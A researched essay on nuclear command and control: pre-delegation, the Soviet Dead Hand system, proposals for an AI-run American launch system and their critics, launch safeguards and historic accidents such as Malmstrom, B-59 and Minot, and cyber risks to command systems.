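In 1957 President Eisenhower secretly authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president, an arrangement known as pre-delegation.

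Commanders could also be cut off without an attack. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in 2017 that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. The commander there, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed similar authority to subordinates, who regularly lost contact with Hawaii. A routine radio fault could therefore leave an officer far from Washington to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

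President Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Cuban missile crisis, and President Johnson approved similar ones in 1964. Until October 1968, another plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if the attack was conventional and no matter who carried it out. Johnson then approved a limited response against the country responsible. The old plan had committed the United States to destroying a country that might have done nothing, because planners had to choose the targets before they knew who would attack.

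Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that forms of American pre-delegation lasted until at least the mid-1980s. He later said that President Clinton had quietly cut pre-delegation back around 1993 but left the codes with the military. In 2016 a State Department advisory board ruled out pre-delegation, except possibly when leaders cannot be reached, which is the main case it was meant for. The current American rules are secret.

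In Britain's version of the same idea, each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. Former officials say the letter may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or join an ally.

Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that pre-delegation can frustrate an enemy's first-strike plans but makes it more likely that someone confused or unauthorised will use a weapon. The Soviet Union reduced its reliance on individual officers by automating much of the launch process.

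### How Dead Hand works

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, gives the clearest recent account of the system. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, explains that people use "Dead Hand" loosely for the whole Soviet method of retaliating after a decapitation strike. Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of several communication systems that can carry the launch order. The sequence runs as follows:

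1. Early-warning sensors report an attack, and the leadership sends a preliminary command. This launches nothing, but it allows command posts to transmit a launch order later. In Blair's account, the message contains part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally keeps to itself.
2. The command posts wait for the leadership's launch order. If it comes, they pass it on.
3. If a post loses contact with the leadership, it checks for nuclear explosions on its own territory, using sensors that detect signs such as ground shock, flashes, radiation and air pressure.
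4. If contact is lost and the sensors confirm explosions, the post can issue the launch order itself.
5. Command missiles, which carry radio transmitters, fly over the country for about half an hour and broadcast the order. Surviving missiles in silos launch without any action by their crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence saw two Soviet missiles take off 40 minutes apart. Blair learned from his interviews that the first missile had relayed a launch order to the second, which then flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a test range in Kamchatka.

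The preliminary command protects against a false trigger, because loss of contact and an explosion are not enough without it. But if an attack killed the leaders before they sent the command, the reserve posts would have no permission to act. Leaders could avoid that problem by sending it early in a crisis, but then a single nuclear accident that also cut communications could meet both remaining conditions.

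### Participants' accounts and rumours

Blair interviewed people who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details of his account. He wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical steps and that everything else was automatic. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three duty officers were in the bunker. In an extract from the book *The New Fire*, published in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, one low-ranking officer makes the launch decision. The accounts agree that people were present but differ on whether they could refuse to launch.

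The popular story that a computer alone could destroy the world is partly true. According to Podvig, the system could work automatically in the 1980s, but a Soviet document shows that it did not operate that way at the time. According to the document, a proposal to run the system automatically was getting too little attention. Even under that proposal, it would have done so only during a crisis.

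Two Soviet participants, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, told *Wired* in 2009 that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Their account fits Podvig's description of Soviet policy, which from the early 1970s relied mainly on retaliating after absorbing an attack. But it is the recollection of people with an interest in defending the system, and nobody has shown that a Soviet leader ever held back because of Perimeter.

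### Its present condition

In September 2026 a group of news organisations reported that Russia had rebuilt Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to trace large deliveries between 2018 and 2024, including more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.

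The records are good evidence of a major upgrade, but Podvig rejects the word "reactivated". A unit history found by one of the news organisations shows that the post had been operating for some time, and he sees no sign that its function has changed. The post is also only one of several reserve posts, some of which are aircraft.

Experts disagree about the motive. Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Yesina (2026) in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth of Norway's military academy points to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, but the work started before the United States first used them there in 2025, so they cannot explain why it began. Podvig considers a command post that can survive an attack a normal part of any nuclear force.

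Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that the system can now operate in either "automated" mode, in which a person completes the last step, or "automatic" mode, in which no one does. Podvig doubts that the difference matters much at a reserve post. If an officer's instructions are to turn a key when a red light comes on, automating that step changes little.

He worries more about the assessment of early warning and, in Russia, the preliminary command. Yarynich described a case in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Most of the officers therefore acted as a check on the mistake, but one division responded as automatically as a machine would have.

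### The case for an American system

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, think the United States may need to automate its response because it has less and less time to react to an attack, a problem they call "attack-time compression" (*America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, 2019). Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, while ballistic missiles need half an hour or less. They cite an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. An enemy who thought the president would not have time to respond might be tempted to attack.

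They consider three other solutions and find drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, an option they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to frighten them into arms control, but this would fail if a rival refused to negotiate.

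Their fourth option is an AI system that would "detect, decide, and direct". The president would choose in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then identify an attack, select the matching response and send the order. They accept that AI often fails, and that it could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way AI learned the board game Go. Their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the United States chooses. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) renewed the proposal. They asked whether the present system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know."

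The proposed system would be riskier than the Soviet Perimeter system in one respect. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, whereas the proposed system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would automate launch on warning, so a false alarm alone could start a nuclear war.

### Objections to the proposal

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". The simplest objection is that American submarines can already retaliate after a first strike. They would still need an order, but the United States could secure one without having a machine judge an attack within minutes, either by better protecting its command posts and the president's successors or by giving officers limited advance permission.

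The case for automation is stronger for Russia, which keeps much more of its nuclear force on land than the United States does. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

Faster decisions also do little against weapons that sensors miss. If a stealthy cruise missile reached Washington undetected, neither the president nor an AI using the same sensors would have any warning before it exploded.

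If an automatic system fired missiles by mistake, no one could call them back. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* accepts that decision time has shrunk, but notes that early Cold War bombers had crews who could be recalled.

An adversary might also try to fool a machine that decides whether to launch. Faking or hiding an attack could work against any warning software. A rival who learned how this system matched responses to attacks could also choose the attack that would draw the mildest response. Officers can be fooled too, but they may change their minds if they notice that an attack seems suspiciously convenient for someone.

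### Why giving up the choice can add leverage

Lowther and McGiffin want to use automation to deter an attack on the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz (*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026) warn that an aggressor could also use automation. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. NATO might doubt the threat, since a sensible leader would back down rather than carry it out.

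Giving the decision to a machine removes that moment. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. Similarly, a computer programmed to fire would not weigh the cost of retaliation, and NATO would have the last chance to avoid a nuclear strike.

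Handing the launch decision to a machine strengthens a threat only if the opponent knows about the machine and believes nobody can switch it off. A leader has good reason to keep a secret override, and an opponent who suspects one will take the threat less seriously. If both sides automate their threats, neither can back down. The leader also gives up the chance to correct a mistake, such as a false sensor report of a NATO aircraft.

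### The experiment on British MPs and the public

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports three survey experiments in Britain that tested this reasoning. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 in which President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on.

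The participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help NATO cross it. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Participants | Expected nuclear use if NATO acted | Support for acting anyway | Expected accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed acting, compared with 10.9% | 13 points higher |
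| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Lower, but the difference could be chance | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (about 39% for both) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

People in the first experiment were told explicitly that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments left this sentence out, which weakened the contrast and made the test harder.

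Automation made the public, but not the MPs, more likely to believe the threat. The MPs were still less willing to defy an automated threat. A nine-point difference among 117 people is about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment tested neither explanation.

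*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compares the effect of automating a threat with the effect of making it explicit. The MPs had first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit threat controlled by Putin raised their opposition to acting by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18. Most of the change therefore came from making the threat explicit, which needs no new technology.

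The versions differed mainly in who or what controlled the launch, so the experiments are fair evidence that automation can affect how people react to a threat, but much weaker evidence about what leaders would do. A prime minister in a real crisis would have secret intelligence, allies to consult and a chance to negotiate, and most MPs never make such a decision. The scenario also left no doubt that the machine was on, though whether it was on would probably be the main question in a real crisis. No one asked Russian leaders whether they would accept losing control.

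### Three degrees of automation

Launch systems differ in how much control they leave people. Under full automation, the machine launches when its conditions are met. Under automatic delegation, it transfers authority to an officer, who decides. A third kind of system only recommends a launch, and a person must approve it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also describes a person "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. If an attack killed that person or cut their link to the system, the system would be fully automatic.

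A simple condition shows when any of these would make nuclear war less likely:

r × d + m > f

Here d is the yearly chance of a decapitation strike without the system, and r is the share of such strikes that the system would deter. Each year, the system would have a chance m of preventing a mistaken launch, by letting leaders wait, and a chance f of causing one.

Suppose d is 1 in 10,000, the system would deter half of these strikes, and m is zero. The system then lowers the risk only if it launches by mistake less than once in 20,000 years. Engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a false launch to show this with 95% confidence from experience alone. They could run simulations much faster, but could simulate only situations they had thought of.

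| Arrangement | Would retaliation survive the leader's death? | What would have to be true for it to lower the risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Yes, if the machine survives | False launches are extremely rare, and enemies know about the system and believe it works |
| Automatic delegation to an officer | Yes, if the officer survives | The officer has evidence apart from the machine's and may refuse, but enemies still expect retaliation |
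| Recommendation that a person must approve | Only if someone entitled to approve survives | The person has time, other evidence and real freedom to say no |

A system that waits for nuclear explosions before responding could make m larger, because a leader who trusts it does not have to act on a doubtful warning. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov described this benefit. Lowther and McGiffin's system would lose most of it by acting on the warning itself.

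A machine that only recommends a launch does not solve the problem of decapitation, because the person who must approve the launch may be dead. It might help a living leader by sorting evidence faster, but a leader in a hurry may approve its recommendations automatically.

Automatic delegation leaves the launch decision to an officer, who might notice what the sensors cannot, such as foreign radio stations reporting an accident instead of a war. Retaliation becomes less certain the more freely that officer may refuse to launch. Deterrence can survive this uncertainty, because even a 50% chance of losing dozens of cities should deter almost any government. A state that can already count on its submarines to retaliate gains little from removing the officer.

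## Preventing launches by accident or without authority

Missile crews work with equipment that could start a war, but they have no authority to launch on their own. Safeguards have to prevent a launch caused by a rogue crew, a forged order or a mistake, without blocking a real order from the president.

### Between a missile crew and a launch

A Minuteman crew checks a launch message against a sealed card kept in a safe with two locks, and each of the two officers can open only one lock. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War* retells a 1971 report of a crew who recorded a launch message as a practical joke and played it to the officers relieving them. The recording alarmed the new crew, but they could not normally have launched anything without outside confirmation.

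The two-person rule applies to all work on the weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines it as requiring both people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised, so a guard who does not know the task cannot be the second person.

In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, Wiese writes that the officers unlock the missiles with the code in the order, then turn a key and three switches at the same moment. One person cannot reach all of them. Turning them together sends a single "launch vote", and the missiles need votes from two crews in different centres to launch. The voting also helps ensure that an authorised launch goes ahead, the "always" side of the dilemma, because other crews can override one that tries to block it.

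Permissive action links (PALs) put a coded lock on the weapon itself. Similarly, the launch or arming systems of long-range missiles and heavy bombers need a code from outside.

Other parts of a warhead protect it against fire, lightning and crashes. A switch called a stronglink keeps electricity away from the detonators until a person enters a particular pattern of pulses. A weaklink, which the warhead also needs to explode, fails in a fire before the stronglink does, disabling the weapon. The Department of Defense requires the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident.

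A Pentagon official told Congress, in answers reported by the Federation of American Scientists, that the United States also aims its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime so that one launched by accident would land there. This protects less against a rogue crew, because loading a strike plan is part of the normal launch sequence.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
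| Authentication codes | A forged order | A genuine order given for a bad reason |
| Two-person rule and separated keys | One officer acting alone or making a slip | Two officers who agree, or who both skip a check |
| Votes from two launch centres | One rogue crew | Two rogue crews |
| Unlock code sent with the order | Any number of crews who lack the code | Someone who has obtained the code |
| Personnel screening | People with known signs of unreliability | People who hide those signs or develop them later |

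Screening starts with a background investigation, a medical check and an interview, and supervisors keep reviewing people afterwards. Wiese notes that the screening also removes officers who seem unlikely to turn their keys when ordered.

### Submarines and other nuclear states

Knight-Boyle reports that launching from an American submarine requires four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. A submarine has no second crew elsewhere to vote on the launch. Crews that had lost contact with the government could still physically launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting submarines with a device that requires a code from outside. Submarines were the last to get such a lock partly because they are hard to reach.

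British submarines can fire without a code from London. This would let a commander act on the prime minister's letter, but it means Britain still accepts the risk that the United States removed in 1997. Several officers have to act together to fire, which protects against a rogue captain.

Pakistani officials say that their weapons have coded locks and a version of the two-person rule, but outsiders cannot check this. China and India long relied on the simpler safeguard of storing most warheads apart from the missiles, so that crews could not fire them without authority. Separate storage makes launching slower, though, and the practice is declining as both countries put missiles on submarines and China fills new silos.

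### Was the launch code eight zeros?

According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the locks on the Minuteman force were a formality for years because Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set every one to 00000000. Crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that nobody had dialled in anything else. In January 2004 Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, asked Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks. McNamara said he had personally seen to it that the Air Force installed them. When Blair told him about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

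The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military about it. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It added that a launch involves codes that are not kept in the control centres (Commonplace Facts, 2020). Blair agreed that this was true after 1977 but disputed it for the years before.

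Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. Under the 1973 manual, the eight dials on the unlocking panel stayed at zero "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had crews turn a switch and included no step for entering a code, which suggests that the dials stayed at zero for a wartime launch too. Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, according to which SAC needed to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. If SAC had to remove the code in 1977, crews had it until then, so Blair's main point holds even if the Air Force is right about the zeros.

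A launch still needed two crews, so one officer could not have started a war alone, even with the code set to zeros. But four officers acting together could have fired a squadron's missiles without an order. SAC accepted this because it worried more about a lock blocking a wartime launch than about a crew launching on its own. That is a defensible answer to the always/never dilemma, but if McNamara remembered correctly, the civilians in charge did not know that SAC had chosen it. If the denial were true in its fullest sense, and crews had always needed a code from outside, the leaders would have had the control they thought they had. But nobody could have used the missiles if an attack had cut the crews off before the code arrived.

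SAC changed the system in 1977 mainly to save money. It wanted fewer crews working more often, so it let one officer sleep during a shift. That weakened the two-person rule, and a real unlock code made up for it. Officers could sleep only with the control centre's blast door shut, but some crews later weakened this protection by leaving it open, according to an Associated Press investigation described in Business Insider's *The Door Between Terrorists And Secret Launch Codes Reportedly Left Ajar*.

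### Malmstrom, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command wanted the first ten Minuteman missiles ready at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Their design required commands from two launch centres, but only one was finished. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes how the base's airmen wired the critical part of a second launch unit into the finished centre, so that a double crew sitting together could turn all four keys. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, and all ten were on alert five days later.

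Phillips, drawing on Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, goes further, saying that a single operator could have launched a missile because the enabling equipment and codes were in one place. Hallsell's account is more detailed and comes from the missile wing's historian. In both accounts, people at one site could do what the design required two sites to do.

As a precaution, the Air Force closed the silo lids and disconnected the explosive charges that would have blown them open, so a missile that fired by accident would have exploded in its silo. After a real launch order, maintenance crews would have had to reconnect the charges and run clear. Colonel Burton Andrus, the wing's commander, later said that being 99% sure against an accidental launch was "not good enough" when the risk was a world war. Crews repeatedly took missiles off alert when they found faults.

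No missile launched. The lasting fix was to finish construction, and by July 1963 all 150 of the base's missiles were on alert. The early Minuteman had other weaknesses. According to Blair, its 1962 manual warned of a malfunction that met about half the conditions for a launch. Crews could hold off an accidental launch for two hours and forty minutes. After that, he writes, the plan was to park a truck on the silo lid in the hope that it would fall in and crush the missile.

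### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal it to surface. The US Navy did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the description had not reached B-59. The submarine had been out of radio contact, and its crew was in extreme heat and bad air.

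In the popular version, three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine group, voted no. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) tells it this way, and Common Dreams (2014) adds that the rules required a unanimous vote.

Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov did not describe a formal vote. Other submarine commanders from the same mission doubted that Savitsky went that far. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft fired past it and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken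 this for an attack and dived to fight.

Soviet orders required Moscow's permission to fire the torpedo, but it apparently had no lock to enforce them, and some officers remembered being told informally that they could use it if attacked. The danger was therefore real in every account of the incident. The claim that Arkhipov's vote prevented nuclear war is much less certain, although he may well have helped to calm the captain. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In 1972 they agreed to bar ships from shining searchlights at each other's bridges and aircraft from simulating attacks on ships, but neither measure added locks to nuclear torpedoes.

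### Six warheads flown from Minot

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement and should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale the next morning. It sat there for hours more before a ground crew noticed the warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

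Staff had changed which missiles were to be moved, but the people collecting them used an old list. Nuclear and dummy missiles were in the same bunker. The bunker team, the drivers, the loading crew and the bomber's navigator could each have caught the mistake. The navigator checked only the missiles under one wing, which were dummies.

The missiles were not armed, so the main dangers were that someone could steal them or that a crash could scatter plutonium. In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, fired the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, as the watchdog group POGO notes. The Air Force also began storing nuclear missiles apart from other missiles and created a new command for its nuclear forces.

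It also brought in stricter inspections. The general in charge later admitted this was "as much punishment as it was rigor", according to Mother Jones' *That Time We Almost Nuked North Carolina* (2014). In 2014 a drugs investigation revealed that missile officers were cheating in their monthly exams, and 92 lost their certification, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a climate of fear in which officers felt they needed perfect scores. The exams were meant to show commanders who was competent, but the pressure for perfect scores made the results less reliable.

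### An Indian missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It killed nobody, and Pakistan's military described it as unarmed. Two days later, after Pakistan had made the incident public, India said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired the missile.

The Indian air force's inquiry blamed officers for departing from standard procedure, and the government dismissed three of them that August. When one challenged his dismissal in court, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged into the launcher. India also announced a review of its procedures but did not agree to Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

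The BrahMos was a conventional weapon, so the accident provides little evidence about the locks on India's nuclear missiles. It matters because of how it might have looked to Pakistani officers, who had under four minutes between the missile crossing the border and its impact, and could not see what it carried. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan prepared a similar missile to strike back but held off. Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the accident immediately. The two countries have agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos.

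### How safeguards wear away

In a crisis, leaders want weapons ready quickly, and safety rules often slow that work, as they did at Malmstrom. During the same days in 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia. The fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles that, according to Phillips, any of the pilots could have fired at his own discretion. Safeguards are therefore likely to be weakest during a crisis, when a mistaken launch would look most like the start of a war.

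When a check almost never finds anything, people stop believing it matters. The Minot flight and the BrahMos launch both began with routine handling. In July 2008, less than a year after the Minot flight, three officers at Minot fell asleep while holding classified launch-code devices, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Some safeguards also create dangers. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air-defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and instead sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but a car raced onto the runway and stopped them.

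In November 1961, SAC lost every link to its warning radars at once, because supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 flying near the radar at Thule, Greenland, confirmed by radio that there had been no attack. SAC later used an airborne B-52 as one of three ways to check on Thule. In January 1968, a bomber on that duty caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off. Phillips writes that designers could not then rule out that this would set off a nuclear explosion, and if it had, all three checks would have indicated an attack.

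### Normal accidents or high reliability

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, closely linked systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually, and Sagan applied this theory to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In the abstract of his conference paper *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons for pessimism about nuclear weapons: backup devices often share hidden weaknesses, failures spread quickly, and people with careers and budgets to protect learn too little from near misses.

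Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, asked why aircraft carriers and air traffic control have so few disasters. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they and others identified, including leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, authority for those closest to a problem, constant training, and learning from mistakes. On this view, nuclear forces can be very safe if they are run well.

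The two sides disagree most clearly about backups. Suppose a mistake has to pass n checks, each of which misses it with probability q, and there is a chance c that some shared cause defeats them all. The mistake gets through with probability

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If five checks each miss one mistake in ten, and their failures have no shared cause, one mistake in 100,000 gets past all of them. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a shared cause defeats every check at once, about one mistake in 990 gets through, and a sixth check hardly changes that. At Minot the checks were formally separate, but each group could assume that another had already checked. In a 2004 paper, Sagan called this pattern "social shirking" and argued that adding guards or inspectors can make it worse.

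The high-reliability side can point out that no country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority in eight decades. Many of the remedies in these cases, such as separate storage and better training, were also good high-reliability practice. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The Department of Defense also distinguishes reliability, which means that a weapon works as intended, from safety, which depends on how it fails. A force can therefore be excellent at launching on time without being good at avoiding accidents.

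Evidence on whether the Air Force learns from nuclear incidents is mixed. Blair counts nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, some of which involved deliberate rule-breaking. The number may be high because things often go wrong, or because people report small problems honestly, as high-reliability theory recommends. A case from 2014 is clearer. Three airmen damaged a nuclear-armed missile in its Colorado silo, and the Air Force did not tell a team of experts who were then reviewing the nuclear force, according to CBS News' *Air Force withheld nuclear mishap from Pentagon review team* (2016), so the team could not learn from the accident.

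Training and discipline seem most useful against everyday lapses like the one at Minot. They help less when a shared fault defeats several checks or when leaders order people to bypass a safeguard, as at Malmstrom. Keeping fewer weapons ready to fire would help in those cases because fewer things could go wrong quickly. In *On the Brink*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Sagan argues that no American policy goal requires more than a thousand weapons on a "hair trigger". Defenders of high readiness would reply that a slower force is easier to destroy.

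### Replacing the crew with software

Automated checks avoid human failings such as boredom, cheating in exams and assuming that a colleague has already looked. A scanner that kept each missile locked in its rack until its record matched the shipping order would probably have stopped the Minot flight. A code lock on B-59's torpedo would have made the captain's state of mind matter much less. Both devices could only block actions, so the worst result of a failure would be that a legitimate action was blocked.

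Software that turned the keys would remove the people who might refuse to launch. Torges fears that automated forces would lose this check, but it is already weak in a Minuteman squadron, where at least four of the five crews must refuse to prevent a launch. If each crew had an independent 50% chance of refusing, the launch would go ahead 81% of the time. If the chance were 90%, it would go ahead about 8% of the time.

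Replacing the crews with software would do more harm to the protection against mistakes. Suppose each of the five crews had a 1-in-1,000 chance of accepting a false order as real. If their errors were independent, at least two crews would accept it about once in 100,000 times. Five copies of a program with the same error rate would tend to make the same mistake, which would raise the risk to about 1 in 1,000. The software would have to be a hundred times more accurate than a crew to match the present arrangement.

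People can also notice that an order makes no sense even when its codes are correct. According to a disputed story summarised on the forum MetaFilter, missile crews on Okinawa received launch instructions by mistake during the Cuban crisis. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at the site, refused to act because the alert level was too low and some of the targets were in uninvolved countries. Other missile veterans have challenged the story, partly because they found no proof that Pacific forces were at the alert level it describes. Software could easily compare an order with the alert level, but it would be harder to write a rule in advance for every target that an officer might find strange.

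## Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems

Missile crews, warning officers and the president all act on information they get from screens and messages. A hacker who broke into the computers that deliver this information could mislead them from another continent, without stealing a code card or bribing an officer.

As of 2018, no government had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, according to *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Most of the public evidence comes from audits, accidental faults and attacks on other kinds of computers.

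### Why a launch is the hardest thing to cause

An intruder might try to cause a launch, block one, make a warning system report an attack that isn't happening, or steal secrets.

A forged order could cause an American launch only if it had the right authentication and unlock codes and crews in two control centres accepted it after checking it against sealed cards. Hacking a computer does not reveal what is on those cards, which are kept in safes. The president's own code reportedly exists only in physical form (Borja, 2019, *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*). Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer rate a faked launch order "less credible" than the other dangers they studied, though they think the risk may grow.

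Bruce Blair was less reassured. In an op-ed reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), he warned that Minuteman missiles respond to a short stream of code and are "indifferent about the code's source". If a command bypassed the crews, nobody could question it. He also learned from military officials of a weakness that had alarmed the Navy. According to an excerpt in Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017), the Navy then changed its procedures so that submarine crews verify any unexpected launch order through a second source. This check works even if the first channel is insecure, but a crew that cannot reach the second source might not carry out a genuine order.

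Causing a launch is harder for an intruder than causing confusion, because a launch requires defeating every safeguard, while confusion may require defeating only one. If an intruder had a 1-in-10 chance of getting past each of five independent safeguards, the chance of getting past all five would be 1 in 100,000, but the chance of getting past at least one would be 41%. Real safeguards are neither equally strong nor fully independent, so these numbers only illustrate the gap.

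### How the easier outcomes could start a war

A cyberattack that produced a false warning of incoming missiles could lead a president to order a nuclear launch. Because American officers look for confirmation from satellites and radar, an intruder would have to corrupt both, or the software that combines their data. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think a third country or a non-state group is the most plausible culprit. A state about to attack would be more likely to blind the warning system to hide its own missiles.

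Blocking every launch order would be difficult, since orders travel by telephone, satellite, radio and aircraft. Losing only some of these links could still be dangerous in a crisis, because leaders might not know whether they faced a fault or the start of an attack. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 also blocked the power company's customer phone lines, so people could not find out what was happening. An intruder who cut the lines between Washington and Moscow would similarly remove the quickest way to clear up a misunderstanding.

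In July 2025 hackers used flaws in widely used office software to breach the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads. Officials said they knew of no loss of classified information. Secrets can also leak without a breach. In 2021 the research group Bellingcat found that American soldiers had put details of nuclear bases in Europe on public flashcard websites while studying for their duties. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds that data from phones and apps can reveal the routines of people who work with nuclear weapons, which an enemy could use to deceive or blackmail them.

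Stolen secrets could make war more likely if they revealed the locations of submarines or mobile missiles. The thief might be tempted to strike first, and the victim might fear such a strike. The victim also can't easily tell an intruder's purpose, because access that lets someone copy files may also let them disable the system later.

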